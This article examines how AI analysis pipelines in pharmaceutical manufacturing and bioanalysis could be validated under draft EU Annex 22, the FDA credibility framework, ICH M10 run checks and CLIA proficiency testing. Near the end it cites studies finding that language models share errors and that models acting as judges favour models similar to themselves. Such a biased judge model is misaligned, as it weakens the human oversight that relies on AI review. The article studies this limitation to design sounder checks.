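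In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what can happen without such subgroups. A client had built an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked plausible to the person who approved it. When the client compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a high rating. That site did packaging, but the model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. When it found no familiar words such as "sterile", it rated events low or medium, including some that should have been rated high. Testing the packaging site as a separate subgroup would probably have exposed the problem earlier.

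The process expert also sets the acceptance criteria, again before testing. Under clause 4.3, these should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate.

Measuring it can take a lot of data. If human analysts make gross errors in 2 of 100 AUC tables, the 95% confidence interval for their true error rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even if their true rate is exactly 2%, the example pipeline would need 149 runs without a gross error to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) notes in its response to the consultation that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible.

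### Test data and how often developers use them

The test data should cover the full range of the intended use, and each subgroup should be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The draft gives no numbers. To rule out a 5% error rate in each of five subgroups, a manufacturer needs 59 error-free results in each, or 295 in total.

Each test item also needs a correct answer, or label. Manufacturers should verify the labels by a process that makes errors very unlikely, such as independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The draft discourages generated test data and expects anyone who uses them to justify this fully. This complicates testing the example pipeline, because simulation is the easiest way to produce a table with a known AUC. A tester could give that reason for using simulated tables and add real tables whose AUC two experts have calculated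 separately.

The rules on independence are stricter than anything in Q2. If a company sets test data aside from a larger pool, the model's developers should never have had access to the test data. The repository that holds the test data should log every access and change, and there should be no copies elsewhere. A company that cannot separate its staff this way may pair a developer who might have seen the test data with a colleague who has not.

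Manufacturers should also record which data they have used for testing, when, and how many times. Repeated use can inflate a score even if nobody looks at the answers. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 90%. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, purely by chance. Its accuracy on new cases will still be 90%.

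The draft uses "validation dataset" in the machine-learning sense, to mean data that developers use to tune the model. This can mislead laboratory readers, because the counterpart of a laboratory's validation study is the final test on data that played no part in development.

### Confidence thresholds, monitoring and human review

Under the draft, a system in use should also log a confidence score for each prediction, where applicable. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided". During testing, the system should record which features of the data led to each decision, and a reviewer should check that they are relevant. For example, if all the defective vials in a test set were photographed by one camera, a vial inspection model might score well by recognizing that camera's images instead of the defects.

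Once the model is in operation, the manufacturer monitors its performance and checks regularly that the inputs still fall within the intended use. If the model or the process around it changes, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest the model.

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as for any manual task. Depending on the risk, the person may have to review every output. Such review can fail, as it did when reviewers approved all of the deviation tool's wrong ratings. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can find specific mistakes, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. For the example pipeline, a tester could count how many reviewers notice that an AUC of 18.8 leaves out the tail.

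### Identical inputs and identical outputs

All of these clauses apply only to models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (they give identical outputs for identical inputs). Models that might give different outputs for identical inputs "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft applies the same words to generative AI and large language models. They may be used for non-critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that their outputs are suitable.

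The draft excludes "probabilistic" models, meaning those that can return different outputs for the same input. A vial classifier that reports an 87% probability of a defect is still deterministic if it reports 87% every time it receives the same image. An AI agent, however, may write different code on each run and so return different results. Cui and Alexander found that setting the temperature to zero does not reliably prevent this. In any case, the draft excludes language models by name.

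Under Q2, laboratories measure an assay's repeatability and intermediate precision and compare the results with a limit, so an assay whose results differ by 1% from run to run can pass. Annex 22 would rule out a language model for critical use without requiring anyone to measure how much its outputs vary.

Determinism does have practical value. An investigator can reproduce a deterministic model's mistake by running the same input again. The manufacturer can also rerun a stored input every morning and know that a different output means something in the system has changed, whereas with a model that varies, the difference might be due to chance.

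A deterministic model can be consistently wrong, and it needs as many test cases as a model whose output varies. Its error rate is the share of tables on which it always fails. For a model that varies, the error rate is the chance of failure averaged over all tables. The same formula gives the number of error-free runs needed for both.

### The case for the exclusion

The draft gives no reason for excluding these models, but EMA's later questions to experts, listed in its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), suggest some of the regulators' concerns. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (controls placed around a model) can prevent or detect incorrect recommendations and fabricated data, how they could remain effective when the model changes, and what risks arise when they are outside the manufacturer's control. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models regardless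 of guardrails and oversight.

Drapeau sets out a fuller case by comparing language models with the draft's other clauses:

- A company that buys access to a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it cannot prove that the test cases were absent from them.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability a model gives to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true.
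- The supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

A language model that always gave the same answer would still have these problems, so they are better reasons for caution than random variation. Some can be partly solved. Testers can use newly simulated tables, which cannot have been in the training data, and a company can keep the model version fixed by running a downloaded model on its own computers. The problems with explanations and confidence scores are harder to solve. A tester could run the pipeline several times and treat disagreement between runs as a sign of doubt, but this would miss any mistake that every run makes.

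### The critics' reply

ISPE wants manufacturers to be allowed to use language models in critical work when they can justify it through science and risk management. It also objects to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and the draft doesn't explain what "direct impact" means. ISPE points to the FDA's graded approach as an alternative.

In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, Klimas argues that a language model resembles an analytical method or a trained operator more than a calculator. People in critical jobs sometimes reach different results from the same information. Manufacturers accept this because they test operators on known cases, monitor their work and requalify them periodically.

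Klimas's precedent is the visual inspection of sterile medicines, where human inspectors are known to miss defects. In the Knapp method, inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to estimate how often they reject each one. An automated system is acceptable if it performs at least as well. If inspectors rejected a vial containing a fibre in 40 of 50 inspections, the machine would have to reject it at least 80% of the time. Testers could compare the example pipeline with human analysts in the same way, using tables that contain known errors in units or sampling times.

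The comparison with people has a weakness, which Klimas partly concedes. AI failures can be more abrupt, more systemic and harder to anticipate than human ones. Ten copies of one model will probably share every blind spot, which is unlikely among ten analysts. Klimas accepts that some uses may have to remain off limits, such as irreversible, high-impact decisions to release a batch.

Much of the dispute depends on what the AI pipeline replaces. Laboratories tolerate some variation in a measurement, but they expect their software to calculate the same result from the same readings. If the pipeline replaces that software, it is reasonable to require identical outputs. If it replaces an analyst who decides whether a mistimed blood sample is usable, the old process also varied, so a measured limit on variation makes more sense.

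### The consultation and the current status

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports from an April conference that one of the main themes was that the guidance should not ban particular technologies. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in an interview that the drafters could keep the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models, or look instead at a model's impact on patients and products and at how a company can reduce the risks (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

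EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the second was for the drafting group to review the experts' contributions in private. EMA had invited academics, other regulators and industry, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics. The prepared presentations therefore came largely from groups that had asked for looser rules.

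In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The workshop suggests that EMA may relax the exclusion, but the agency has not announced a decision.

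### The FDA's credibility framework

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One use it lists is predictive modelling of how the body handles a drug, which is close to the work of the example pipeline. The draft excludes drug discovery and internal uses, such as allocating resources, that do not affect patients, drug quality or study results.

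A company does not validate the model in general. It collects evidence that the model's output is credible for one "context of use", which is the model's specific role in answering a question. There are seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
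5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong decision. The FDA assigns no numbers to these and relies on expert judgement. In its first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill volume of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

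Higher risk calls for stricter acceptance criteria and more detailed evidence. The company should test the model on data independent of the development data and report confidence intervals for its performance. If a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The FDA also suggests repeatability or reproducibility studies to help quantify uncertainty, so a company can measure variation much as a laboratory does under Q2.

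If the evidence is not sufficient at step 7, the company can do more testing, add controls, or change the model or its proposed use. It can also add other evidence so that less depends on the model. The draft sets no numerical limits, so a company cannot be sure in advance what the FDA will accept. The agency therefore encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early.

The framework was still a draft in August 2026, according to Drapeau, and the FDA does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final version would not be binding, but existing manufacturing law already applies to AI. Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

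### Both drafts applied to the example pipeline

The example pipeline analyses blood concentrations from patients, so Annex 22 would not cover it. A similar agent that calculated the drug content of tablets from instrument readings would be doing manufacturing work. The table compares the likely treatment of both, assuming each relies on a language model.

| Use | Draft Annex 22 | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
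| Tablet content; the agent's result alone decides whether a batch goes on sale | Critical use, so excluded | High risk |
| Tablet content; a conventional program also calculates every result | Probably excluded, depending on the meaning of "direct impact" | Probably medium risk |
| AUC; the agent's result alone sets the next dose in a trial | Outside its scope | High risk |
| AUC; a conventional program also calculates every result | Outside its scope | Probably medium risk |
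| Summary of how often staff use each instrument | Non-critical; a qualified person checks the output | Outside its scope |

The second program reduces the agent's influence only on the steps that the program carries out independently. If the agent misreads the units while cleaning the table, and the program then uses the cleaned table, both will return the same wrong AUC, so the program has to start from the original file.

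A manufacturer could also use the agent to write a calculation script, have an expert review it, and then run only the script. The script would give identical outputs for identical inputs. Because it is explicitly programmed, it would fall under the usual rules for computerised systems rather than Annex 22. This would work for a fixed calculation such as tablet content or AUC, but the script could not handle an unfamiliar table format or decide what to do about a mistimed sample.

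## Known samples and repeat analyses in every batch under ICH M10

Laboratories validate a method before routine use, and most of the evidence called for in the European and US drafts is also gathered before routine use. ICH M10 also covers the routine work, with quality control (QC) samples in every run and repeat measurements of some patients' samples. An AI pipeline can use both checks, but repeat analysis is much weaker evidence when the same AI model does the work twice.

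### What a run contains

A run is a set of samples that a laboratory measures together, using one calibration curve to convert the measurements into concentrations. Chromatography separates the drug from other substances before a detector measures it. The table lists what ICH recommends including in a chromatography run, using plasma as the example.

| Sample | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Plasma with nothing added | Shows whether plasma alone gives a signal |
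| Zero sample | Plasma with the internal standard | Shows whether the internal standard gives a signal that looks like the drug |
| Calibration standards, at six or more concentrations | Plasma with known amounts of drug | Provide the curve that converts signals into concentrations |
| QC samples, at least two each at low, medium and high concentration | Plasma with known amounts of drug | Test the concentrations that the curve gives |
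| Study samples | Plasma from people who took the drug | Provide the results that the study needs |

The internal standard is a substance that behaves like the drug, ideally the drug itself with some atoms replaced by heavier isotopes. The laboratory adds the same amount to every calibration standard, QC sample and study sample. If some of the sample is lost during preparation, the drug and the internal standard decrease by the same proportion, so their ratio still gives the right concentration.

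The low QC sample contains at most three times the lowest concentration that the method can quantify. The medium sample is at about 30% to 50% of the calibration range, and the high sample is at 75% or more of the range's upper limit. A run needs at least six QC samples or 5% of the number of study samples, whichever is higher, so a run with 240 study samples needs at least twelve.

The laboratory spreads the QC samples through the run so that it can detect if the instrument drifts partway through. ICH also wants study samples to be "bracketed" by QC samples. Participants in a discussion of the draft guideline could not agree on what this meant and recommended deleting the sentence (Booth, Vazvaei and colleagues, 2019, *AAPS Workshop Report on ICH M10*), but ICH kept it.

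### The acceptance rule

The laboratory first checks the calibration curve by using it to calculate the concentration of each standard. At least 75% of the standards, covering six or more concentrations, must come within 15% of their nominal values (20% for the lowest). If a standard fails, the laboratory may drop it and fit the curve again, provided enough remain. Dropping the lowest or highest standard narrows the range, and the laboratory must then reanalyse any study samples that fall outside it.

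At least two thirds of all QC samples, and at least half of those at each concentration, must be within 15% of their nominal value. The limit is 20% for ligand binding assays, which detect a drug by its attachment to an antibody or another binding molecule.

Suppose the QC samples contain 3, 40 and 80 µg/L. The laboratory measures 3.2 and 2.4 at the low level, 41 and 47 at the medium level, and 78 and 85 at the high level. The 2.4 is 20% too low and the 47 is 17.5% too high, but the run passes because four of the six results are within the limit, including at least one at each level. If both low samples had failed and the other four had passed, the total would be the same, but the laboratory would have to reject the run because it would have no evidence that it could measure low concentrations.

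After a failure, the laboratory prepares all the study samples again, unless it finds a technical cause that justifies injecting the prepared samples a second time.

The two-thirds rule is older than M10. According to FDA training slides, the agency's 2001 guidance required four of every six QC samples to pass, and its 2018 guidance changed this to 67%. Four out of six is 66.67%, so laboratories wondered whether they now needed five. The FDA confirmed that four were enough.

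Training material from ICH (2024) shows how a failure in one batch can invalidate the results of another. In its example, a laboratory prepares one run as two batches, with 16 QC samples in all and the calibration standards only in the first batch. Both QC samples at one concentration fail in the first batch, and so do the calibration standards. All the QC samples in the second batch pass, but the laboratory cannot use that batch's results because it has no valid calibration curve to calculate them from.

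### How often a mediocre method passes

The smallest run has two QC samples at each of three levels. To calculate its chance of passing, let p be the chance that one QC sample is within the limit, let q = 1 − p, and assume that the six results are independent.

At any one level, the chance that both samples fail is q², so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − q². The chance that this happens at all three levels is (1 − q²)³. These runs have at least three passing samples, but the rule requires four. The only way to have exactly three is one pass and one failure at every level. A single level gives that result with probability 2pq, since either sample can be the one that fails. Subtracting these cases gives

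P(run passes) = (1 − q²)³ − (2pq)³

The table adds the standard deviation that would produce each value of p if the errors were normally distributed around the true concentration.

| Chance that one QC sample passes | Standard deviation of results | Chance that a run passes | Chance that ten runs in a row pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 99% | 92% |
| 80% | 11.7% | 85% | 20% |
| 68% | 15% | 65% | 1% |
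| 50% | 22% | 30% | Under 0.01% |

A mediocre method therefore usually passes a single run, and even a method that gets half of its QC samples wrong passes almost one run in three. The third row shows the least precise method that could meet M10's 15% validation limit, and it would fail about a third of its runs. A laboratory's record over many runs is much more informative than any single pass.

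The rule is better at catching an error that affects the whole run. Suppose a badly prepared calibration makes every result 20% too high, with a random scatter of only 3%. Almost all the QC samples will then fail, and the run will almost certainly fail too. But if every result is 10% too high with the same scatter, about 95% of the QC samples still fall within the limit and the run passes 99% of the time, so a pass is very little evidence against a moderate shift.

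As a further check for this, ICH has the laboratory combine the QC results from all accepted runs at the end of a study. If their overall accuracy or precision misses the 15% limit, the laboratory has to look for the cause. In a bioequivalence study, which compares two versions of a medicine, the regulator may reject the data. The workshop participants wanted ICH to remove this provision. As Booth and colleagues report, they argued that every result came from a run that had already passed, and that an occasional stray QC result can distort the overall figures. Judging by the table, ICH seems to have been right to keep the provision, because individual runs are too small to expose a poor method reliably. However, the combined figures leave out rejected runs, so they make the method look somewhat better than it is.

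### When study samples differ from the QC samples

QC samples are useful only if they resemble the study samples. ICH M10 therefore requires at least two QC levels to fall within the range of concentrations measured in patients. If patients' results unexpectedly cluster at one end of the calibration curve, the laboratory should stop the analysis and either add QC samples there or narrow the curve's range.

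A laboratory can also detect problems by checking the internal standard's signal, which should be about the same in every sample because each receives the same amount. In one example in the ICH training material, the average signal was 36% lower in the study samples than in the calibration standards and QC samples, although it varied little within each group. Something in the patients' plasma or its handling was affecting the study samples but not the QC samples. ICH calls this a major issue that the laboratory must resolve before anyone accepts the data.

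### Why laboratories measure real samples twice

Incurred samples come from people or animals that have taken the drug, and they can differ from QC samples in ways that affect the measurement. A laboratory makes a QC sample by adding drug to blank plasma, so the sample contains no metabolites, the substances the body makes from the drug. Some metabolites can turn back into the drug in the tube or during analysis, according to FDA slides. ICH also mentions differences in how the drug binds to proteins, uneven mixing of samples, and other medicines the patient takes.

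In incurred sample reanalysis (ISR), the laboratory measures some study samples again, in a different run on a different day. Laboratories have debated the practice since a 2006 meeting known as Crystal City III. According to *Identifying trends and developing solutions for incurred sample reanalysis failure investigations* (Meng, Reuschel and Bennett, 2011), the FDA recommended it in 2007, and European and Canadian regulators later adopted it. Under M10, laboratories should perform ISR in all pivotal bioequivalence studies, the first trial in humans, the main early trials in each patient population, and the first or main trial in people with liver or kidney disease. For animal studies, once per species is generally enough.

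The minimum is 10% of the first 1,000 study samples and 5% of the rest, so a study with 3,000 samples needs 200 repeats. The laboratory should choose some samples from around the peak concentration and others from later, when the body is eliminating the drug. For each pair it calculates

% difference = (repeat − initial) / mean of the two × 100

In at least two thirds of the pairs, the first and repeat results must differ by no more than 20% of their mean, or 30% for binding assays. Dividing by the mean treats the two results equally, since neither is known to be the better one. If the first result is 10.0 µg/L and the second is 12.2 µg/L, the difference is 2.2/11.1, or 19.8%, and the pair passes the 20% limit.

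The repeat never replaces the original result, so the laboratory cannot choose the number it prefers. A single pair that differs by more than 50% does not require an investigation, but a pattern of failed pairs may, for example if they all come from one patient or one run.

Repeat analysis detects a metabolite turning back into drug only if the amount converted changes enough between the two measurements. Suppose a sample contains 10 µg/L of drug and enough metabolite to produce another 10 µg/L. If 5% of the metabolite turns back into drug before the first measurement and 30% before the second, the laboratory finds 10.5 and 13.0 µg/L. These results differ by 21% of their mean, so the pair fails. If 20% turns back before each measurement, the laboratory finds 12.0 µg/L both times, and the pair passes even though both results are 20% too high.

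### How many repeats are enough

Rudzki, Biecek and Kaza (2019), in *Incurred Sample Reanalysis*, calculated how well the test separates good methods from bad ones. They imagined that a laboratory repeated every sample in a study, and that K of the N pairs would match. Since it actually repeats only n of them, the number of matching pairs it sees follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back:

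P(k pairs match) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance of passing is the sum of this probability over every k that meets the two-thirds criterion. With 100 study samples, the laboratory repeats ten and needs seven matches. If only half of all pairs would match, the laboratory still passes 16% of the time. With 1,000 samples and 100 repeats, a method that poor has almost no chance of passing.

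The next table shows some of their results for the numbers of repeats that regulators ask for.

| Study samples | Repeats | Matching share at which a method has a 5% chance of passing | Matching share at which it has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 40.5% | 75.5% |
| 300 | 30 | 54.1% | 74.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 58.8% | 70.2% |
| 5,000 | 300 | 62.3% | 69.1% |

How strict the test is thus depends on the size of the study, which does not affect the quality of the method. Rudzki and colleagues suggest about 30 repeats for every study, but acknowledge that the number cannot be set by statistics alone, because the repeats also have to cover different patients, runs, concentrations and storage times. Participants at the M10 workshop argued that the test checks the method rather than each sample, and proposed keeping the 10% share with a minimum of 20 repeats and a maximum of 100, but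 ICH adopted neither limit.

The 20% limit also allows for a good deal of random error. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation about √2 times that of one result. If a method has a standard deviation of 10%, the difference has one of about 14%, and about 84% of pairs will match. If the method's standard deviation is 15%, about 65% will match, just under the two-thirds criterion. A method that is barely precise enough can therefore fail even without a problem specific to the patients' samples.

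### Published results of reanalysis

Failures are uncommon. Meng and colleagues tested more than 250 analytes (the substances being measured) at a contract laboratory in 2008 and 2009, and nine of them (fewer than 4%) failed at first. Lee and Wickremsinhe (2018), in *A decade of incurred sample reanalysis*, found that fewer than 5% of individual samples at the drug company Eli Lilly missed the limit. *Incurred sample reanalysis in AstraZeneca small molecule portfolio* (2018) draws on 550 clinical studies, describes failures as very rare, and concludes that companies should do less of this testing.

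These figures come from organizations that pay for the repeats or sell them, and they leave out any problems that laboratories fixed earlier because they knew the test was coming. Still, judging by these figures, the criterion seems loose compared with normal performance. If fewer than 5% of pairs usually miss the limit, a method has clearly deteriorated when 25% miss it. Rudzki and colleagues calculated that such a method would still pass at least 80% of the time in a study of 300 samples or more.

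One case shows the problem that the test is meant to find. *Development and Validation of a Novel LC-MS/MS Method for a TDM-Guided Personalization* describes a method for measuring busulfan, a drug that children receive before a stem cell transplant. Doctors adjust the dose to the measured exposure, and the margin between too little and too much is narrow. When the researchers measured QC samples three times, the results varied by an acceptable amount, less than 15%. But repeated results on the children's own samples varied by 10% to 40%, averaging 17%. When the researchers prepared the samples with more organic solvent, the variation fell to 10% with one new procedure and 4% with another.

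In another case, the repeat results passed but still looked suspicious. *Strategies for Developing Sensitive and Automated LC-MS/MS Assays of a Pharmaceutical Compound* describes a four-week rat study in which the laboratory reanalysed 24 blood samples. For the drug, 19 of the 24 repeats were within 20% of the first result, more than the two thirds needed to pass. But the differences ranged from −9% to +41%, and the largest were all positive. Differences for the drug's metabolite in the same samples never exceeded about 12%. ICH advises laboratories to investigate large or systematic differences even when the test passes overall.

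### Known tables in every job

The example pipeline might receive 60 patient tables in one job. Following M10's minimum, the tester would add six simulated tables with known AUCs, two each at low, middle and high clearance, and scatter them among the real ones. The simulated tables should have the same kinds of file names, units and gaps as the patients' tables. A separate program compares the six results with the true values before anyone sees the others. If the simulated tables fail, the program holds back all the patient results, including those that look fine.

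The two-thirds rule would be a poor acceptance criterion here because it is meant for small errors, where a 16% error is hardly worse than a 14% error. If the pipeline returns an AUC a thousand times too large for one table in six, the job should fail even if the other five are correct. A better rule would require all six to be within 5%.

Even this rule catches some faults much better than others. If an update to the AI model makes the pipeline misread the units in every table, all six known tables will be wrong and the program will stop the job. But if the pipeline makes unrelated mistakes in a random 5% of tables, about three of the 60 patients will get a wrong AUC. The chance that at least one known table is also wrong is only 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, so about three out of four such jobs would pass.

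The evidence accumulates from job to job, as it does for a laboratory. After 50 jobs, the tester has results for 300 known tables. If all the results are correct, the tester can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, provided that the tables were all different and nobody changed the pipeline during those jobs.

What counts as a batch also matters. The ICH training material defines one as samples that the same group of analysts handles during a fixed period, with the same reagents and under the same conditions. An agent that writes one script and applies it to all 66 tables comes close to this, because the known tables test the same code that produces the patients' results. If the agent writes new code for each table, a correct answer on one is much weaker evidence about the next, and the job resembles 66 small runs with a known sample in only six of them. An agent that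 works through all the tables in one long session may change its approach, which is a reason to place known tables at the beginning, middle and end.

As a counterpart to the internal standard, the pipeline could also log how many rows it discarded from each table, how it extrapolated the tail and how often its code crashed. If it discards no rows from the known tables but a tenth of the rows from the patients' tables, the known tables are probably too clean to show whether the patients' results are right.

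### Analysing real tables again

To mirror incurred sample reanalysis (ISR), the tester selects 10% of the patients' tables and has the pipeline analyse them again from scratch on another day. The second run must not have access to the code, notes or results of the first, because it may copy them. The selection should include difficult tables, such as those where samples are missing or the drug has a long half-life, just as a laboratory reanalyses samples from both the peak and the elimination phase.

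M10's 20% limit is too wide for comparing repeat AI-run analyses. Suppose the first run omits the tail of the example curve and returns 18.8 mg·h/L, while the second includes it and returns 20.6. The results differ by 9% of their mean (1.8/19.7), so the pair would pass even though the runs used different methods and the first was clearly wrong. An AUC calculation has no measurement error to allow for, so a limit of 1% would be reasonable, and the tester should investigate every pair that exceeds it.

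The rule against replacing the original result is also worth copying. Someone who can run an agent several times and keep one answer may choose the one that suits them, even unintentionally. If the runs disagree, a person should find out why and correct the mistake using a procedure written beforehand.

Repeat analyses use real data with all its faults, so they can reveal problems that simulated tables miss. Cui and Alexander traced differing answers to choices in data preparation, and those choices hardly arise in a clean simulated table.

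### What agreement between runs is worth

Two runs can also agree on a wrong answer, as two measurements do when the same amount of metabolite turns back into drug each time. The more often this happens, the less useful the repeat is. Suppose the pipeline analyses 1,000 tables twice and gets 100 wrong in each run. For simplicity, assume that when both runs get a table wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

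| Share of the first run's errors that the second repeats | Tables on which the runs disagree | Wrong answers on which they agree | Error rate among agreeing tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 180 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |

If the errors in the two runs are independent, agreement is strong evidence that a result is correct, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 1%. The rate stays at 10% if the second run repeats every error, and the tester cannot distinguish this case from a flawless pipeline by looking at the repeats, since neither produces any disagreements. Two runs of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt, so a mistake caused by the training or the prompt is likely to recur.

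Using a different model for the second run helps less than it would if models made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and models pick wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

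Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are both right 95% of the time must agree often. Even with this correction, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, which is a problem when one model is used to review another's work.

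Part of this pattern may come from the questions themselves. A more accurate model gets fewer easy questions wrong, and some of the questions it still misses may be misleading or have a faulty answer key, which would lead every good model to the same "wrong" answer. Both papers rely largely on questions with fixed options and on models from 2025 or earlier. An agent analysing data can go wrong in many more ways, so two agents may be less likely to make an identical mistake by chance. The 2026 studies of data analysis covered earlier still point in the same direction as the two papers, because AI analysts clustered around a few approaches while human teams used a wider range.

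Using a second model is still better than running the first one again, and any disagreement between the two is useful. For a calculation as well defined as an AUC, though, a conventional program that starts from the original file is a better comparison because it does not share the model's training. A human analyst could repeat a few of the tables that require judgement.

### Adding a known amount to a real table

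Standard addition is another technique that does not rely on agreement. ICH accepts it as one solution for medicines that also occur naturally in the body, such as testosterone and vitamin D, because plasma without them can be hard to find for the standards. The laboratory divides a sample into equal portions, adds a different known amount of the substance to each portion except one, and measures every portion. The increase in signal for each added amount provides a calibration in that patient's own plasma. The method works only if the signal rises in a straight line with concentration. Participants at the M10 workshop doubted that it was practical for studies with many samples, because every sample becomes several.

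Copying a table takes little effort, and the technique works for AUCs because the area under the sum of two curves is the sum of their areas. Suppose the pipeline has returned an AUC of 31.0 mg·h/L for a real patient whose half-life is about 7 hours and whose blood was sampled at the same times as in the example. The tester copies the table and adds to each concentration the value that the example curve would have at that time after a dose of 50 mg instead of 100 mg. The added curve has a true AUC of 10 mg·h/L, so the pipeline should return about 41.0 mg·h/L for the copy in a new session.

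If the pipeline always omits the tail, two ordinary runs will still agree, but in this test the AUC will rise by only 9.4 instead of 10, which is 6% too little and fails a 5% limit. If it always treats nanograms as micrograms, the AUC will rise by 10,000. The tester can detect both errors on a real table, with its gaps and odd formatting, without knowing the patient's true AUC.

The added curve should have roughly the same half-life as the patient's, because the pipeline extrapolates the combined tail as a single exponential. The test also misses any error of the same size in both versions, because subtracting one result from the other removes it. For instance, if the pipeline has attached another patient's table to this patient's name, the AUC will still rise by exactly 10.

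## Proficiency testing rounds under US clinical laboratory law

A laboratory runs the ICH M10 checks itself, on samples it has prepared or already measured. In the proficiency testing (PT) that CLIA requires, an outside organization supplies the samples and grades the results. A laboratory that measures glucose, for example, must get at least four of five samples right in each of the year's three rounds. PT catches very poor laboratories but passes many mediocre ones, and its grades mean little if a laboratory handles the samples differently from patients' specimens.

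### From enrolment to results

The laboratory first chooses a proficiency testing program approved by the Department of Health and Human Services. According to eCFR, only nonprofit organizations and public bodies or their agents may run a program, and each test needs at least ten participants. The laboratory must stay with its program for a year before it can switch. In January 2020, about 36,000 laboratories had to take part, according to CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). This rule substantially revised the 1992 regulations, and its main changes to proficiency testing took effect in July 2024.

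PT is required only for tests on a federal list. CMS and the CDC chose additions for the 2022 rule from 199 substances for which at least three programs already offered samples. They narrowed these to 29 based on the number of tests done nationally, importance to health, and whether programs could produce enough stable samples. They excluded vitamin D because its test methods were not standardized enough. The current list includes troponin, which helps doctors diagnose heart attacks, and hemoglobin A1c, which they use to monitor diabetes. For tests not on the list, a laboratory must check its accuracy in some other way at least twice a year. *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a CLIA brochure for laboratories, gives the example of splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory.

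When the glucose samples arrive, staff test them alongside the day's patient specimens and report the results by a deadline. A late or missing report scores zero, although a laboratory may be excused for a missing report if it had suspended patient testing. A typing error counts as a wrong result.

The program then has 60 days after the deadline to send out grades. Since rounds are about four months apart, a fault that begins just after one round could affect patients for around six months before a failing grade reveals it. Daily quality control (QC) samples are a much faster check. The brochure tells laboratories that fail a round to look back for patients whose results may also have been wrong.

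### How programs set the assigned value

For a numerical test, a program can set the assigned value, which the regulations call the target value, in several ways. It can use a reference method, an established procedure of known accuracy, or average the results of all participants after removing outliers. If no reference method is available, it can average only the results of a peer group, meaning laboratories with similar instruments, methods or reagents. MLO describes the use of reference methods as uncommon, and CMS reports that programs generally use peer groups.

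Programs can also appoint at least ten referee laboratories, each with a satisfactory PT record of a year or more in the test concerned. For a yes-or-no test, such as one for HIV antibodies, the correct answer is whichever one at least 80% of the referees or 80% of all participants give. A program must try both groups before it leaves a sample ungraded. Laboratories receive an artificial score of 100% for an ungraded sample and have to check their accuracy themselves, so a perfect score does not always mean that anyone confirmed the answers.

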